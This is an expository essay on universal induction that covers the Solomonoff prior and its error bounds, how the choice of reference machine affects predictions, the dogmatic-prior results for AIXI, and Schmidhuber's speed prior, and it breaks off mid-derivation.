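# Simplicity Priors in Universal Induction and What They Predict About Agents

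## Predicting by weighing every program

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of how to predict the next item in a sequence from the items so far. Its hypotheses are computer programs. A universal predictor keeps every program that could have produced the data, gives shorter programs more weight, and predicts whatever the weighted collection makes likely. Solomonoff (1964) founded the theory in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* by proposing to set the probability of a sequence by the lengths of the inputs that make a universal computer print it. He offered few rigorous results at the time, but he, Leonid Levin, Marcus Hutter and others proved the main theorems over the following decades.

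The theory makes precise the old advice to prefer simple explanations. It applies to anything that can be written as a sequence, including a person's choices. Those are the difficult case, because a short program that predicts them very well may not contain any account of what the person wants.

### More hypotheses than data

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives the example of a watch that shows one o'clock. It may be one o'clock, or it may be three and the watch is two hours slow, or it may be ten in the morning and a friend has moved the hands forward as a joke. All of these hypotheses fit the observation perfectly, but anyone who gave them equal credence would have no use for a watch. It makes the same point with a street whose first houses are numbered 1, 2 and 3. Most people expect 4 next, but the next number would be 5 if the street were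 numbered with 1 followed by the primes.

More data does not remove the difficulty, because for any finite sequence and any continuation of it, some rule produces the sequence followed by that continuation. So a predictor needs weights on its hypotheses before it has data. These weights are called the *prior*.

Bayesian statistics supplies the machinery for using a prior. Write ν for a hypothesis, w(ν) for its weight, and ν(x) for the probability that the hypothesis gives to the data x. The *Bayesian mixture* is the weighted average

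ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) · ν(x),

where the sum runs over all hypotheses under consideration. Once x is in, each hypothesis has the new weight w(ν)ν(x)/ξ(x), so hypotheses that gave the data a high probability gain at the expense of those that did not. The predicted probability that the next symbol is b is ξ(xb)/ξ(x), where xb means x followed by b.

Bayes' rule does not specify which hypotheses to include or how to weight them. Equal weights work for a short list, but on an infinite list each hypothesis would get a weight of zero, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a statistician who spreads belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens between 0 and 1. The hypothesis that all ravens are black, a proportion of exactly 1, then has prior probability zero, and no number of black ravens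 can raise it.

### Programs and their lengths

Solomonoff's list of hypotheses is the list of all programs. A *universal machine* is a computer that can run any program; Alan Turing described the first one in 1936. Choosing a universal machine amounts to choosing a programming language. The Church–Turing thesis, which is widely accepted though not provable, is that such a machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure. Any hypothesis precise enough to yield predictions by calculation is therefore on the list.

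The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), measures the string's simplicity by the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the chosen universal machine. A string of a thousand nines has low complexity because a one-line loop prints it. A thousand digits from a fair ten-sided die take about 3,300 bits to write out, and almost certainly have no description much shorter than that. Changing the machine changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. However, *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that a bad enough choice of machine makes the resulting error guarantees arbitrarily weak.

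The weight of a program p is 2^(−|p|), where |p| is its length in bits. There are 2ⁿ strings of length n, so if every string counted as a program, each length would contribute a total weight of 1 and the whole sum would be infinite. The standard remedy is to allow only a set of programs in which no program is the beginning of another. If the machine is fed coin flips, heads for 1 and tails for 0, until they spell out a complete program, the chance of getting p is 2^(−|p|). Since no program begins with another, the flips can produce only one program, so the weights add up to at most 1.

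### The Solomonoff prior

The *Solomonoff prior*, M, gives a string x the total weight of the programs that produce it:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p whose output begins with x.

The output only has to begin with x because the true program may have more data to print. For the same reason, each p in the sum includes only the bits the machine must read to print x. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine whose input bits are chosen by fair coin flips produces output beginning with x.

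Prediction is then a ratio:

M(b | x) = M(xb) / M(x).

The denominator is the total weight of all programs that fit the data so far, and the numerator is the part of that weight from programs that go on to print b. For a binary sequence, the ratios for 0 and 1 can sum to slightly less than one, because some programs print x and then nothing more. Some authors rescale the ratios to correct for this.

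The literature contains several definitions that differ in detail but, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) notes, share the key properties. The most common alternative is a Bayesian mixture over probabilistic hypotheses, each with weight 2^(−K(ν)). It agrees with M up to a constant factor, even though every program in M's sum is deterministic. Rathmanner and Hutter explain this with an example of two doors, one hiding a cat and the other a dog. Each possible arrangement is fully determined, but someone who gives 60 percent weight to the arrangement with the cat behind the first door assigns a 60 percent probability to finding it there. Mixtures of deterministic hypotheses can therefore yield probabilities, and the mixtures available here can imitate any computable source of chance.

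M combines two old principles. Epicurus taught that if several theories fit the observations, one should keep them all. William of Ockham's razor, as usually read today, is the rule that one should prefer the simplest. M keeps every program that fits the observations and gives shorter ones more weight. Keeping them all ensures that the true program, if there is one, has a weight above zero and can eventually prevail. Any weighting without zeros would ensure this, even one that favoured long programs over short ones up to some enormous length. The preference for short programs determines what the predictor expects in the meantime and how much error it makes before the true program prevails.

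Any prior that gives positive weight to every hypothesis on an infinite list must favour some over nearly all the others, because the weights have to shrink towards zero to add up to a finite total. Rathmanner and Hutter derive a preference for short programs by starting from indifference. They weight all bit strings of some great length L equally. A program that needs only |p| bits can have anything in the remaining L − |p| places, so 2^(L−|p|) of the strings run it, and its share of the total is 2^(−|p|). They see this as a justification of Ockham's razor. The argument assumes more than it appears to, because equal weight on bit strings is itself a choice, and which strings run which program depends on the machine.

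Hutter's other defence is that any rival prior a short program can compute improves on the universal prior's error guarantee for a true hypothesis by at most a constant. This is a strong reason to use the universal prior for long-run prediction from an unknown source, but a weaker one for a particular short run of data, where a constant can be all that matters.

### Two programs, ten bits apart

Suppose that exactly two programs fit the data so far. Program A is 100 bits long and program B is 110. Their weights are 2^(−100) and 2^(−110), so the odds on A are 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1. These odds depend only on the ten-bit difference in length.

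As long as A and B print the same symbols, the odds between them do not change, because both programs gave each observation probability one. Even a million observations that match both programs leave the odds at 1,024 to 1 in favor of A. When any two hypotheses make the same predictions, their relative odds depend only on the prior.

Now suppose A prints 0 next and B prints 1. The predictor gives 0 a probability of 1,024/1,025, or about 99.9 percent. If the next bit is 1, A's weight immediately falls to zero despite its ten-bit advantage, and B holds all the remaining weight.

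When every program is included, B may not take over after A fails, because variants of A also remain. One of them runs A but flips the symbol at position n, where A failed. It is longer than A by the bits needed to specify n, plus a small overhead for the patch. If n is around a million and has no especially short description, specifying it takes about 20 bits, so B, which is only ten bits longer than A, gets much more weight. If n has a very short description and the machine can encode the patch in few bits, the patched A can outweigh B.

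Hutter derives from this that, after n ones in a row, M predicts a 0 with probability 2^(−K(n)), up to a constant factor. This probability is slightly higher after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. The effect is small, and the sum of these probabilities over all n is finite.

Real behaviour is noisy, so a single observation may not decide between two hypotheses. Suppose that A and B are probabilistic hypotheses with the same ten-bit gap, and that whenever they disagree, each gives 90 percent to its favoured symbol and 10 percent to the other. Each observation of B's favoured symbol then divides the odds for A by nine, so the first lowers them from 1,024 to about 114. After three such observations A is still slightly ahead, and the fourth puts B ahead.

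### How much error to expect

Suppose a program of length k prints the infinite sequence x₁x₂x₃…. At step t, M gives the true symbol the probability M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁), and the error is one minus this probability. The central result is that the errors over the whole sequence add up to at most k ln 2, or about 0.69k.

The proof takes a few lines. For any probability a, 1 − a ≤ −ln a, so the sum of the errors over the first n steps is at most the sum of −ln M(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁). Adding logarithms is multiplying their arguments, and each argument is a ratio whose numerator is the denominator of the next one:

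M(x₁)/1 · M(x₁x₂)/M(x₁) · … · M(x₁…xₙ)/M(x₁…xₙ₋₁) = M(x₁…xₙ).

So the total error is at most −ln M(x₁…xₙ). The program of length k prints this string for every n, so it is included in the sum that defines M, and M(x₁…xₙ) is at least 2^(−k). The total error is therefore at most −ln 2^(−k) = k ln 2. If the program has some other positive weight w, the same argument gives a bound of ln(1/w). The bound is finite because every program gets positive weight, as Epicurus's principle requires, and it is small when the true program is short because Ockham's principle gives short programs more weight.

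For a program of 1,000 bits, the total error is at most 693. The predictor can therefore give the true outcome a probability below one half at most 1,386 times, since each time adds more than 0.5 to the total. A predictor that uses only the shortest program that hasn't yet failed eliminates one program with each failure. There may be nearly 2^1000 shorter programs to eliminate, so counting failures this way gives no useful guarantee. Weighing all the programs at once gives a better one because every large error removes a large share of the total weight.

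The guarantee extends to random sources. If a computable probability distribution μ generates the data, the expected squared differences between M's predictions and the true probabilities have a finite sum, at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Hutter shows in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* that if a predictor that knows μ makes only finitely many mistakes, so does Solomonoff's.

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A source may print zeros for a billion steps and then switch to something intricate. Hutter gives a second bound, on the error still to come after n observations, which replaces K(μ) with the complexity of μ given the data so far, plus a term K(n). If past data already contain most of the information about the source, few errors remain. His example is a sequence that repeats one detailed image with a complexity of about a million bits. The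 first bound allows errors in proportion to that million. Once the image has appeared, describing the rest of the sequence takes only an instruction to repeat it, so the second bound is tiny.

### Why no program computes M

M is incomputable, meaning no program can take a string x and a desired accuracy and return M(x) to that accuracy. But a program can approximate M(x) from below. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a procedure that runs all programs in parallel and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p finishes printing x. The total rises towards M(x), but an observer can never tell how far it still has to rise, because a program that has run for a long time without printing x may still print it later.

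No program can compute M, and this follows from the error bound. If some program could, a slightly longer program could use it to print, at every step, whichever bit has the lower probability under M. That probability is never above one half, so M's error would be at least one half at every step, and its total error would be infinite. But the sequence comes from a program of finite length, so the bound requires the total error to be finite, which is a contradiction.

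Solomonoff called his measure M a "gold standard" for induction, something to approximate. Rathmanner and Hutter compare it to perfect play in chess, which is easy to define but infeasible to carry out. However, a large enough computer could work out perfect chess play, while no computer can calculate M exactly. Priors that penalize a program's running time as well as its length can be computed, but they make different predictions.

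### Predicting an agent

An observer watches someone decide each morning whether to take an umbrella. The record alternates between what the person sees (the sky, the forecast) and what the person does. If M were given the whole record as a single sequence, it would have to predict the weather as well as the person's choices, and the weather is far more complicated than the person's habit.

It is better to treat the agent's observations as given and predict only its actions. A hypothesis is then a program that takes in the observations so far and prints an action. Its weight is still 2^(−|p|), but it need not describe where the observations come from. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, prove that the error bound still holds. For yes-or-no responses that follow a fixed computable rule of complexity k, the total error is at most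 k ln 2 plus a constant, however complex the inputs.

They also show that with the simpler method, which applies plain M to the mixed record, the errors on the responses can add up without limit, even when the rule is to answer "no" every time. This happens because, for suitably chosen inputs, programs that reproduce the inputs so far and then get the response wrong keep too much weight. In the cases they construct, the total error grows somewhat more slowly than the logarithm of the number of responses. The squares of the errors still have a finite sum. Treating the inputs as given is the cleaner method, because its error bound depends on the complexity of the agent.

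Describing a person's behavior may take many bits. If it took a billion (an invented figure), the bound would allow almost 700 million units of error, so it would guarantee little over one human lifetime. A predictor that already had a lot of information about people in general would need far fewer additional bits for any particular person.

The programs in this set-up describe *policies*. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation. "Take the umbrella if the forecast puts the chance of rain above 30 percent" is a policy for a single decision. A *reward function* describes what an agent wants by assigning a number to each action in each situation. It might assign −10 to getting wet, −3 to carrying an umbrella, and 0 to staying dry without one. An agent that had these values and weighed them correctly would follow the umbrella policy, because a 30 percent chance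 of losing 10 is as bad as a certain loss of 3.

An agent's behaviour reveals its policy one action at a time, but not its reward function, and M does not require a program to contain a reward function. One program might store some values and work out the best action, while another stores only the 30 percent rule. If the two always print the same actions, their lengths determine the odds between them, and no observation will ever change those odds.

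The same mathematics can also define an agent, with the roles reversed. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, takes its own actions as given and uses a universal prior over environments to predict its observations and rewards. At each step it picks the action with the highest expected reward. This calculation is incomputable because the prior is incomputable.

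## How the choice of programming language changes predictions

The weight 2^(−|p|) depends on the length of the program p, which depends on the language. A task that takes one line in a language with the right built-in command may take a page in another. There are therefore infinitely many versions of K and M, one for each universal machine, and different versions can give different predictions.

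### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U can run any program, it can run an interpreter for V. So there is a fixed string t, a *translator*, such that U, given t followed by any V-program p, prints whatever V prints given p. Now let p be the shortest V-program for x. Then t followed by p makes U print x, and the shortest U-program for x cannot be longer than that:

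K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|.

A translator t′ in the other direction gives K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + |t′|. The two complexities of a string therefore differ by at most the length of the longer translator. This result, called the *invariance theorem*, holds however long or intricate the string is.

The same argument applies to the whole prior. Putting the translator t in front of a V-program for x gives a U-program for x with 2^(−|t|) times the weight, so M_U(x) is at least 2^(−|t|) M_V(x). If V has a program of length k for some infinite sequence, U has one of length k + |t|, and the total error of M_U over the whole sequence is at most (k + |t|) ln 2. A 100-bit translator adds about 69 to this bound.

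The theorem puts no limit on how long a translator may be. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example, in which s is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine prints s if the first bit of its input is 0, and passes the rest of the input to the ordinary machine if the first bit is 1. It can still run every program, so it is universal, yet it gives s a probability above one half. The translators between the two machines differ greatly in length. Ordinary programs need only one extra bit to run on the second machine, while a translator that lets the ordinary machine simulate the second one has to contain s.

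This example also shows that rigging a machine takes information. By the inequality above, V can make a string simpler than U does by at most the number of bits it takes to describe V to U. If someone picks a machine before seeing the data and can describe it to U in 100 bits, that machine can make the data at most 100 bits simpler than U does.

### How much data cancels a translator

If a change of language shortens hypothesis B by just 100 bits and leaves the length of hypothesis A unchanged, the prior odds of B over A rise by a factor of 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30. With 100-bit translators in both directions, the factor can reach 2^200, because A can grow by 100 bits while B shrinks by 100.

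Data undo the shift at a rate that depends on how far the hypotheses disagree. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.9 on each occasion. A gives it 0.9 and B gives it 0.5. Each time the event happens, the odds for A rise by a factor of 1.8, which is 0.85 bits. Each time it fails to happen, they fall by a factor of five, or 2.32 bits. The average gain per observation is

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits,

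so about 190 observations cancel 100 bits. Luck makes a difference, and most runs would need somewhere between 140 and 240.

Someone who decides every morning whether to take an umbrella makes 190 observations in about six months, but people choose a career or a spouse far too rarely to make that many. The number of observations needed rises steeply as the hypotheses' predictions get closer. Cancelling 100 bits takes about 1,900 observations if B gives the event a chance of 0.8, and about 132,000 if B gives it 0.89. If the two hypotheses always make the same predictions, no number of observations can cancel the 100 bits.

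The result for two hypotheses extends to whole predictors, as Neth (2022) explains in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, using a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. When the versions of M for any two machines are rescaled so that their probabilities add up to one, each is at least a positive constant multiple of the other. Any event with positive probability under one therefore has positive probability under the other. The theorem then implies that, as both receive the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event tends to zero. This can fail on some sequences, but both priors give the set of those sequences probability zero. Defenders of universal induction rely on this convergence when critics call the choice of language subjective.

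### Short records and background knowledge

Convergence is only a long-run guarantee. Hutter concedes that predictions from sequences shorter than a typical translator can be arbitrary. Suppose the data so far are ten zeros. In most languages, a loop that prints 0 forever is shorter than a program that counts to ten and then switches to 1, so M predicts another 0. But a different machine could print ten zeros followed by endless ones unless its first seven input bits are all 1, in which case it passes the rest of the input to an ordinary machine. The sequence that switches to ones then starts with 127/128 of the total weight. After ten zeros, this machine predicts a 1 with a probability of over 99 percent, even though every ordinary program is only seven bits longer on it than on the ordinary machine.

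Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after a puzzle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. An emerald is *grue* if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. All emeralds observed so far are both green and grue, and a language with a primitive word for "grue" makes the grue hypothesis shorter than the green one. So someone has to choose the language before Kolmogorov complexity can show why people are right to expect green.

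The seven-bit machine recovers quickly from a wrong prediction. If the eleventh symbol is a 0, its weight on the odd sequence drops to zero, and its predictions then match the ordinary machine's exactly. But a short record may end before this correction happens.

Hutter's remedy is to write down everything already known, ideally all of science, as a long string y. One can then put y in front of the data x and predict from M(yx). Alternatively, one can give y to the machine as an extra input, so that each hypothesis ν gets the weight 2^(−K(ν|y)), where K(ν|y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs ν when given y. Since y is much longer than a translator between ordinary languages, a predictor that has processed y has probably already made most of the errors that its language would cause. If y includes a manual for the language V, the translator also becomes short, because a program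 can refer to the manual instead of repeating it.

Conditioning on y helps only where y contains evidence about the question. A machine might give a high prior probability to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally up to position n, where y ends, and strangely afterwards. Specifying n takes a few dozen bits, and y contains no evidence against the hypothesis. Hutter therefore claims only that conditioning on y makes predictions less sensitive to the choice among "reasonable" machines.

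### The search for a natural machine

Nobody has found an agreed definition of a reasonable machine. Hutter assumes that the translators between natural machines have a reasonable length. He counts 100 bits as reasonable, and perhaps even 2^30, but not 2^500. A translator of 2^30 bits would allow more than 700 million additional units of error.

Müller tried to define naturalness without choosing a reference machine by hand. He started from the idea that unnatural machines are hard to imitate. In his example, a rigged machine can imitate an ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. A random walk that moves from each machine to one it imitates should therefore spend more time at the ordinary machine.

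After a universal machine reads one bit of input, it processes the rest as some machine would, and the bit determines which one. For at least one of the two bits, the resulting machine is also universal. The walk moves to that machine, or flips a coin to choose between the two if both are universal. If the share of time the walk spends at each machine converged to a long-run value, these values would be weights on the machines. Using them to average the probabilities that all the machines give to a string would yield a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

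Müller proved that the shares do not settle down in this way. He constructed an infinite series of universal machines V₁, V₂, …, in which machine Vᵢ reads i bits. If they are all 0, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise, it turns into the next machine in the series. The chance of moving on from Vᵢ is 1 − 2^(−i), and the product of these chances over all i is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at V₁ has at least that chance of moving down the series forever. Because the walk can drift away like this, its long-run share of time at every machine is zero.

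A symmetry explains the failure more generally. If any machine's outputs are renamed by a fixed computable rule, such as flipping every bit after the tenth, the renamed machine occupies the same place in the network of imitation, so it must get the same weight. There are infinitely many renamings, and infinitely many equal positive weights cannot add up to one. Restricting the walk to a smaller collection of machines can produce proper weights, but renaming the whole collection produces another set of weights that is just as good.

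Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine will run into this ambiguity. His theorems don't prove this, since they cover only his own construction. But the same ambiguity appears in Goodman's puzzle. Flipping every bit after the tenth turns a sequence of zeros into ten zeros followed by ones, so a method unaffected by such renaming can't distinguish green from grue.

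### When the predictor also acts

A passive observer sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it loses the protection that the invariance theorem gives to prediction. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that AIXI has no invariance theorem. A bad choice of machine can permanently ruin AIXI's behaviour.

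Their main construction is the *dogmatic prior*. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The construction starts with any policy π that a program can carry out, such as always doing nothing, along with a universal mixture ξ over environments and a small positive number ε.

1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does what π would do. The first time the agent does anything else, ν starts to pay a reward of 0 and does so forever. Leike and Hutter call this "hell".
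2. Form the new prior ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ. It is still universal, because ξ gives every environment a positive weight and multiplying by ε/2 keeps the weight positive.
3. Let the agent follow π for a while. Everything it observes has the same probability under ν as under ξ, so the odds between them remain at 1 to ε.
4. Compare its options. If the agent keeps to π, both parts of the mixture give the same expected value, V. If it departs from π, the ν part pays nothing. The ξ part has a share of ε/(1 + ε) and pays at most 1, so departing is worth less than ε.

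As long as V is greater than ε, the only optimal action is the one π prescribes. With ε = 0.01, the agent is about 99 percent confident that disobedience leads to hell, and it values disobedience at less than 0.01. If it expects 0.02 from π, it will stick to π, even if some other action would earn the full reward of 1 forever.

The agent does not make large prediction errors. Its estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value, as the theory of prediction would suggest. But it never learns the value of the actions it avoids, so it cannot find out whether the threat of hell is real by obeying. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent receives a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If π gets every third bit right, an AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets only a third right, which is worse than guessing at random.

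They also describe a prior under which AIXI has no preferences if it maximizes reward over only a fixed number m of steps. The machine that defines this prior uses the first m bits of each program as a mask that scrambles the agent's m actions. All masks have equal weight, so every action leads to the same mixture of outcomes and every policy is optimal. This machine is plainly artificial, since it has no program of m bits or fewer.

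These constructions deprive AIXI of most of its claims to be the best possible agent. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed in 2007 to measure an agent's intelligence by its average value over all environments, weighted by a universal prior:

Υ_ξ(π) = Σ w(ν) · V_ν(π),

where V_ν(π) is the value of policy π in environment ν. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the agent and the score use the same prior. If they use different ones, it can get nearly the lowest. To show this, Leike and Hutter take a computable policy with a score close to the minimum and give AIXI a dogmatic prior that makes it imitate that policy. The score itself is just as easy to rig. One can put almost all the weight on an environment that punishes whatever AIXI does first and rewards every other first action. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a universal prior under which it scores within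 ε of the maximum.

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy π has this property. If another policy differs from π at some point, there is a computable environment that leads up to that point, then gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that does what π does and 0 forever to one that does what the other policy does. So no other policy can do as well as π in every environment. They conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory", dependent on the choice of universal machine.

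One could reply that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that such machines should count as unnatural. They consider the proposal to accept only machines with short translators to and from a standard one, but object that someone then has to choose the standard machine, which is the original problem again. Judging by their figures, the proposal would also admit some dogmatic machines. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most seven extra bits when ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction needs roughly enough bits to describe the ordinary machine, π and ε, so a limit on its length would exclude machines with an intricate policy π but still admit those with a simple one such as "do nothing".

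Another defence changes the agent instead of the prior. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, from 2013, adds deliberate exploration to a Bayesian agent. Whichever universal machine defines the prior, the agent's average shortfall from the best achievable value tends to zero in every computable environment. To achieve this, it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also limited because "best achievable" means achievable from the agent's current situation, so an agent in an inescapable trap, where nothing it does matters, satisfies it perfectly.

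Leike and Hutter identify a class of environments in which a purely Bayesian agent learns to act optimally. In these environments, the agent can always get back from any state to any other, and it looks further ahead as time goes on. A dogmatic prior causes harm when the agent believes that a mistake may be permanent. Their theorems show that any proof that AIXI behaves well must assume something about the machine, whereas proofs about long-run prediction need no such assumption. They do not show that AIXI would behave dogmatically on an ordinary machine.

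### Whether M justifies Ockham's razor

In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Tom Sterkenburg rejects an argument for the razor. The argument is that M favours short programs and its predictions converge to the truth whenever the source is computable, so favouring simplicity must be a way to reach the truth. His objection relies on the fact that M can be written as a Bayesian mixture. Each universal machine yields a mixture over all the hypotheses in the class, and each mixture that has only positive weights and that a program can approximate from below corresponds to some universal machine. So favouring what is simple on some machine just means using some weighting of this kind.

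Convergence requires only that the true hypothesis be among the hypotheses considered, which it will be if the source is computable. The error bound of ln(1/w) holds whether or not the true hypothesis got its weight w for being simple. Sterkenburg therefore takes computability to be the substantive assumption of Solomonoff's theory, and holds that the theory gives no independent support to simplicity.

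Leike and Hutter show how little universality requires. They put 99.9 percent of the weight on one hand-picked environment and spread the remaining 0.1 percent according to an ordinary universal prior, and the result is still a universal prior.

Hutter's best reply is his result that no prior computable by a short program improves on the universal prior's error bound by more than a constant. This gives simplicity a role, because the predictor learns simple sources quickly. But "simple", "short" and "constant" are all defined relative to the chosen machine. Someone who thinks in terms of grue can prove the same theorem, and will learn grue patterns quickly and green ones slowly. The result is a good reason to use some universal prior, but it does not favour any particular language, and without choosing one we cannot use the razor to make a definite prediction about the next emerald.

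### Universality against computability

Critics of Solomonoff's theory object that M depends on the choice of programming language and that no program can compute it. Defenders usually answer that all versions of M converge and that programs can approximate M. Neth argues that defenders cannot rely on both answers, because the approximations need not converge.

An approximation that someone can use is a computable prior, p, and every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Hilary Putnam proved this in 1963 by constructing a sequence in which each bit has probability at most one half under p, given the bits before it. The sequence is computable because p is, and its probability falls by at least half with every bit, so it shrinks to zero. The same construction shows that M is incomputable. Giving the approximation more computing time at each step does not help,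 because the whole procedure is still computable and therefore also gives probability zero to some computable sequence.

Two approximations can assign probability zero to different outcomes, in which case the convergence theorem no longer applies to them. In Neth's simple example, p treats every bit as a fair coin flip, and the construction yields an endless string of zeros. Another computable prior might assign that string probability 1. If the data contain only zeros, the two priors will disagree about the next bit forever. Neither is a serious approximation of M, so the example only illustrates the logic, but Neth also cites a theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that covers the general case. If one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, the first must also give positive probability to *polarization*, in which shared evidence drives the two towards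 complete disagreement.

Accepting only approximations that agree on what is impossible would mean excluding some computable sequences from the start, the sort of assumption Solomonoff's theory was meant to avoid. But insisting on universality leaves a prior that no person or machine can use. Even approximating its predictions is difficult. Programs can approach M(x) from below, but they can approximate the ratio M(xb)/M(x), which gives the prediction, only in a weaker sense. Their estimates converge to the right value but may move away from it along the way.

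A defender can answer that a person's real prior is M and that approximations are only tools for reporting it, as a calculator gives a rounded value of π. Neth accepts that this would escape the dilemma if anyone could hold an incomputable prior, but he doubts that a physical agent can, since whatever it represents and acts on is presumably computable. His argument does not apply to Bayesians who regard a prior as a personal opinion and never expected everyone to converge.

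Neth has shown that approximations are not guaranteed to agree, but not that sensible ones would disagree in practice. Still, the dilemma removes the usual reason for ignoring the choice of language, because with a computable prior, both that choice and the method of approximation may affect predictions permanently. Priors that penalize running time, for example, give up universality to gain computability.

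## Priors that charge for running time

The Solomonoff prior does not depend on how long a program runs. A program of a few thousand bits could probably encode the rules of chess, search every line of play, and print whether White can force a win from each legal position, in some fixed order. The list is therefore simple under M, although no real computer could finish the search. In *The Speed Prior*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber (2002) objected that M gives high probability to certain data that are extremely hard to compute, which conflicts with the ordinary idea of simplicity. He proposed weighting programs by speed as well as length.

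Schmidhuber assumes that a machine with limited resources computes the data themselves, without any true randomness, whereas Solomonoff assumed only that some program can compute the probabilities of the data. In the Serious Science lecture *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber points out that most files on a computer took microseconds to compute, a few took hours, and very few took days. He turns this into the postulate that the total prior probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t.

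### Length plus the logarithm of time

The measure of simplicity behind this prior is *Kt complexity*, which is due to Leonid Levin. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, then

Kt(x) = min (|p| + log₂ t(p, x)), taken over all programs p that print x.

Doubling a program's running time raises its Kt score by one, the same as adding one bit to its length. A 100-bit program that runs for a million steps has a Kt score of about 120.

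Because the penalty is logarithmic, it grows slowly with running time. If the chess program needed 10⁵⁰ steps, its running time would add only 166 bits to the program's few thousand. If two programs take n steps and n² steps to print n bits, their penalties differ by log₂ n bits, which is about 20 bits after a million observed bits.

The logarithm makes Kt a measure of the work needed to find x when nobody supplies the program. Someone who searches for x by running programs in order of length has to try about 2^|p| of them before reaching p. If each gets t steps, the search takes about 2^|p| · t steps, and the logarithm of that number is |p| + log₂ t.

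*KT complexity* penalizes running time much more heavily, because it adds the running time itself to the program's length. The usual definition counts the steps needed to produce any single requested bit of x, since otherwise every long string would have a high score just because of its length. Suppose a 100-bit program needs 2,000 steps for each bit of a 1,000-bit string. Printing the whole string takes two million steps, so the program's Kt score is about 121, while a program that simply stores the string scores over 1,000. Under KT, the first program scores 2,100, and the stored copy, which needs only a few steps to look up a bit, scores little more than 1,000. KT thus favours stored strings over computed ones at much shorter running times than Kt does.

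A third option, which Vladimir Vovk took in 1989, is to set a time limit and ignore every program that exceeds it. He considered sources whose probabilities a program can compute within a fixed polynomial time limit, such as n³ steps for n symbols, while reading only about log n bits of instructions. He proved that a single predictor, itself running in polynomial time, succeeds on all of them. But unlike with priors based on Kt, the user has to choose the limit in advance, and a predictor built for n³ steps may fail on a source that needs n⁴.

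### Running every program at once

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), Schmidhuber derived his prior from a procedure called FAST, which adapts a search method by Levin. In each phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps and records their output.

In phase 1, one-bit programs get one step. In phase 2, one-bit programs get two steps and two-bit programs get one. In phase 3, one-bit programs get four steps, two-bit programs get two and three-bit programs get one. Each new phase restarts the earlier programs and doubles their allowances. Because no program is the beginning of another, the allowances in phase i add up to at most 2^i steps.

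Program p prints x in phase i if t(p, x) is at most 2^(i−|p|), or equivalently, if |p| + log₂ t(p, x) is at most i. For a ten-bit program that needs 1,000 steps, this sum is about 19.97. The program fails in phase 19, where it gets 512 steps, and succeeds in phase 20, where it gets 1,024. Kt(x) is the smallest such sum over all programs that print x, so FAST first prints x in phase Kt(x), rounded up.

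FAST prints every string as quickly as the fastest program for it, apart from a constant factor. For example, it prints a string of n ones in a number of steps proportional to n, because a short program prints ones and gets a constant fraction of the time. A procedure that lists all bit strings in order of length needs around n·2ⁿ steps to reach the same string. The constant factor can be as large as 2^(|p|+1), where |p| is the length of the fastest program in bits, so a 100-bit program may take 10³⁰ times longer to print its string than if it ran alone.

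FAST also approximates M(x) from below, since the total weight of the programs that print x in phase i approaches M(x) as i grows. No program can compute how late a phase is needed to get close to M(x), so Schmidhuber concludes that using M amounts to putting all the probability on phases that nobody could ever reach. He prefers to halve the probability with each phase, since each phase takes twice as long as the one before.

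### Two speed priors

This gives the original speed prior:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2^(−i) · Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the first sum runs over all phases i and the second over the programs that print x in phase i.

A simpler formula comes from following one program through the phases. Suppose p first prints x in phase i. It does so again in every later phase, so it contributes 2^(−|p|) times 2^(−i) + 2^(−i−1) + …, which is 2 · 2^(−i) · 2^(−|p|). And since i is |p| + log₂ t rounded up, 2^(−i) lies between half of 2^(−|p|)/t and the whole of it. The contribution of p is therefore between one and two times 2^(−2|p|)/t, and up to a constant factor

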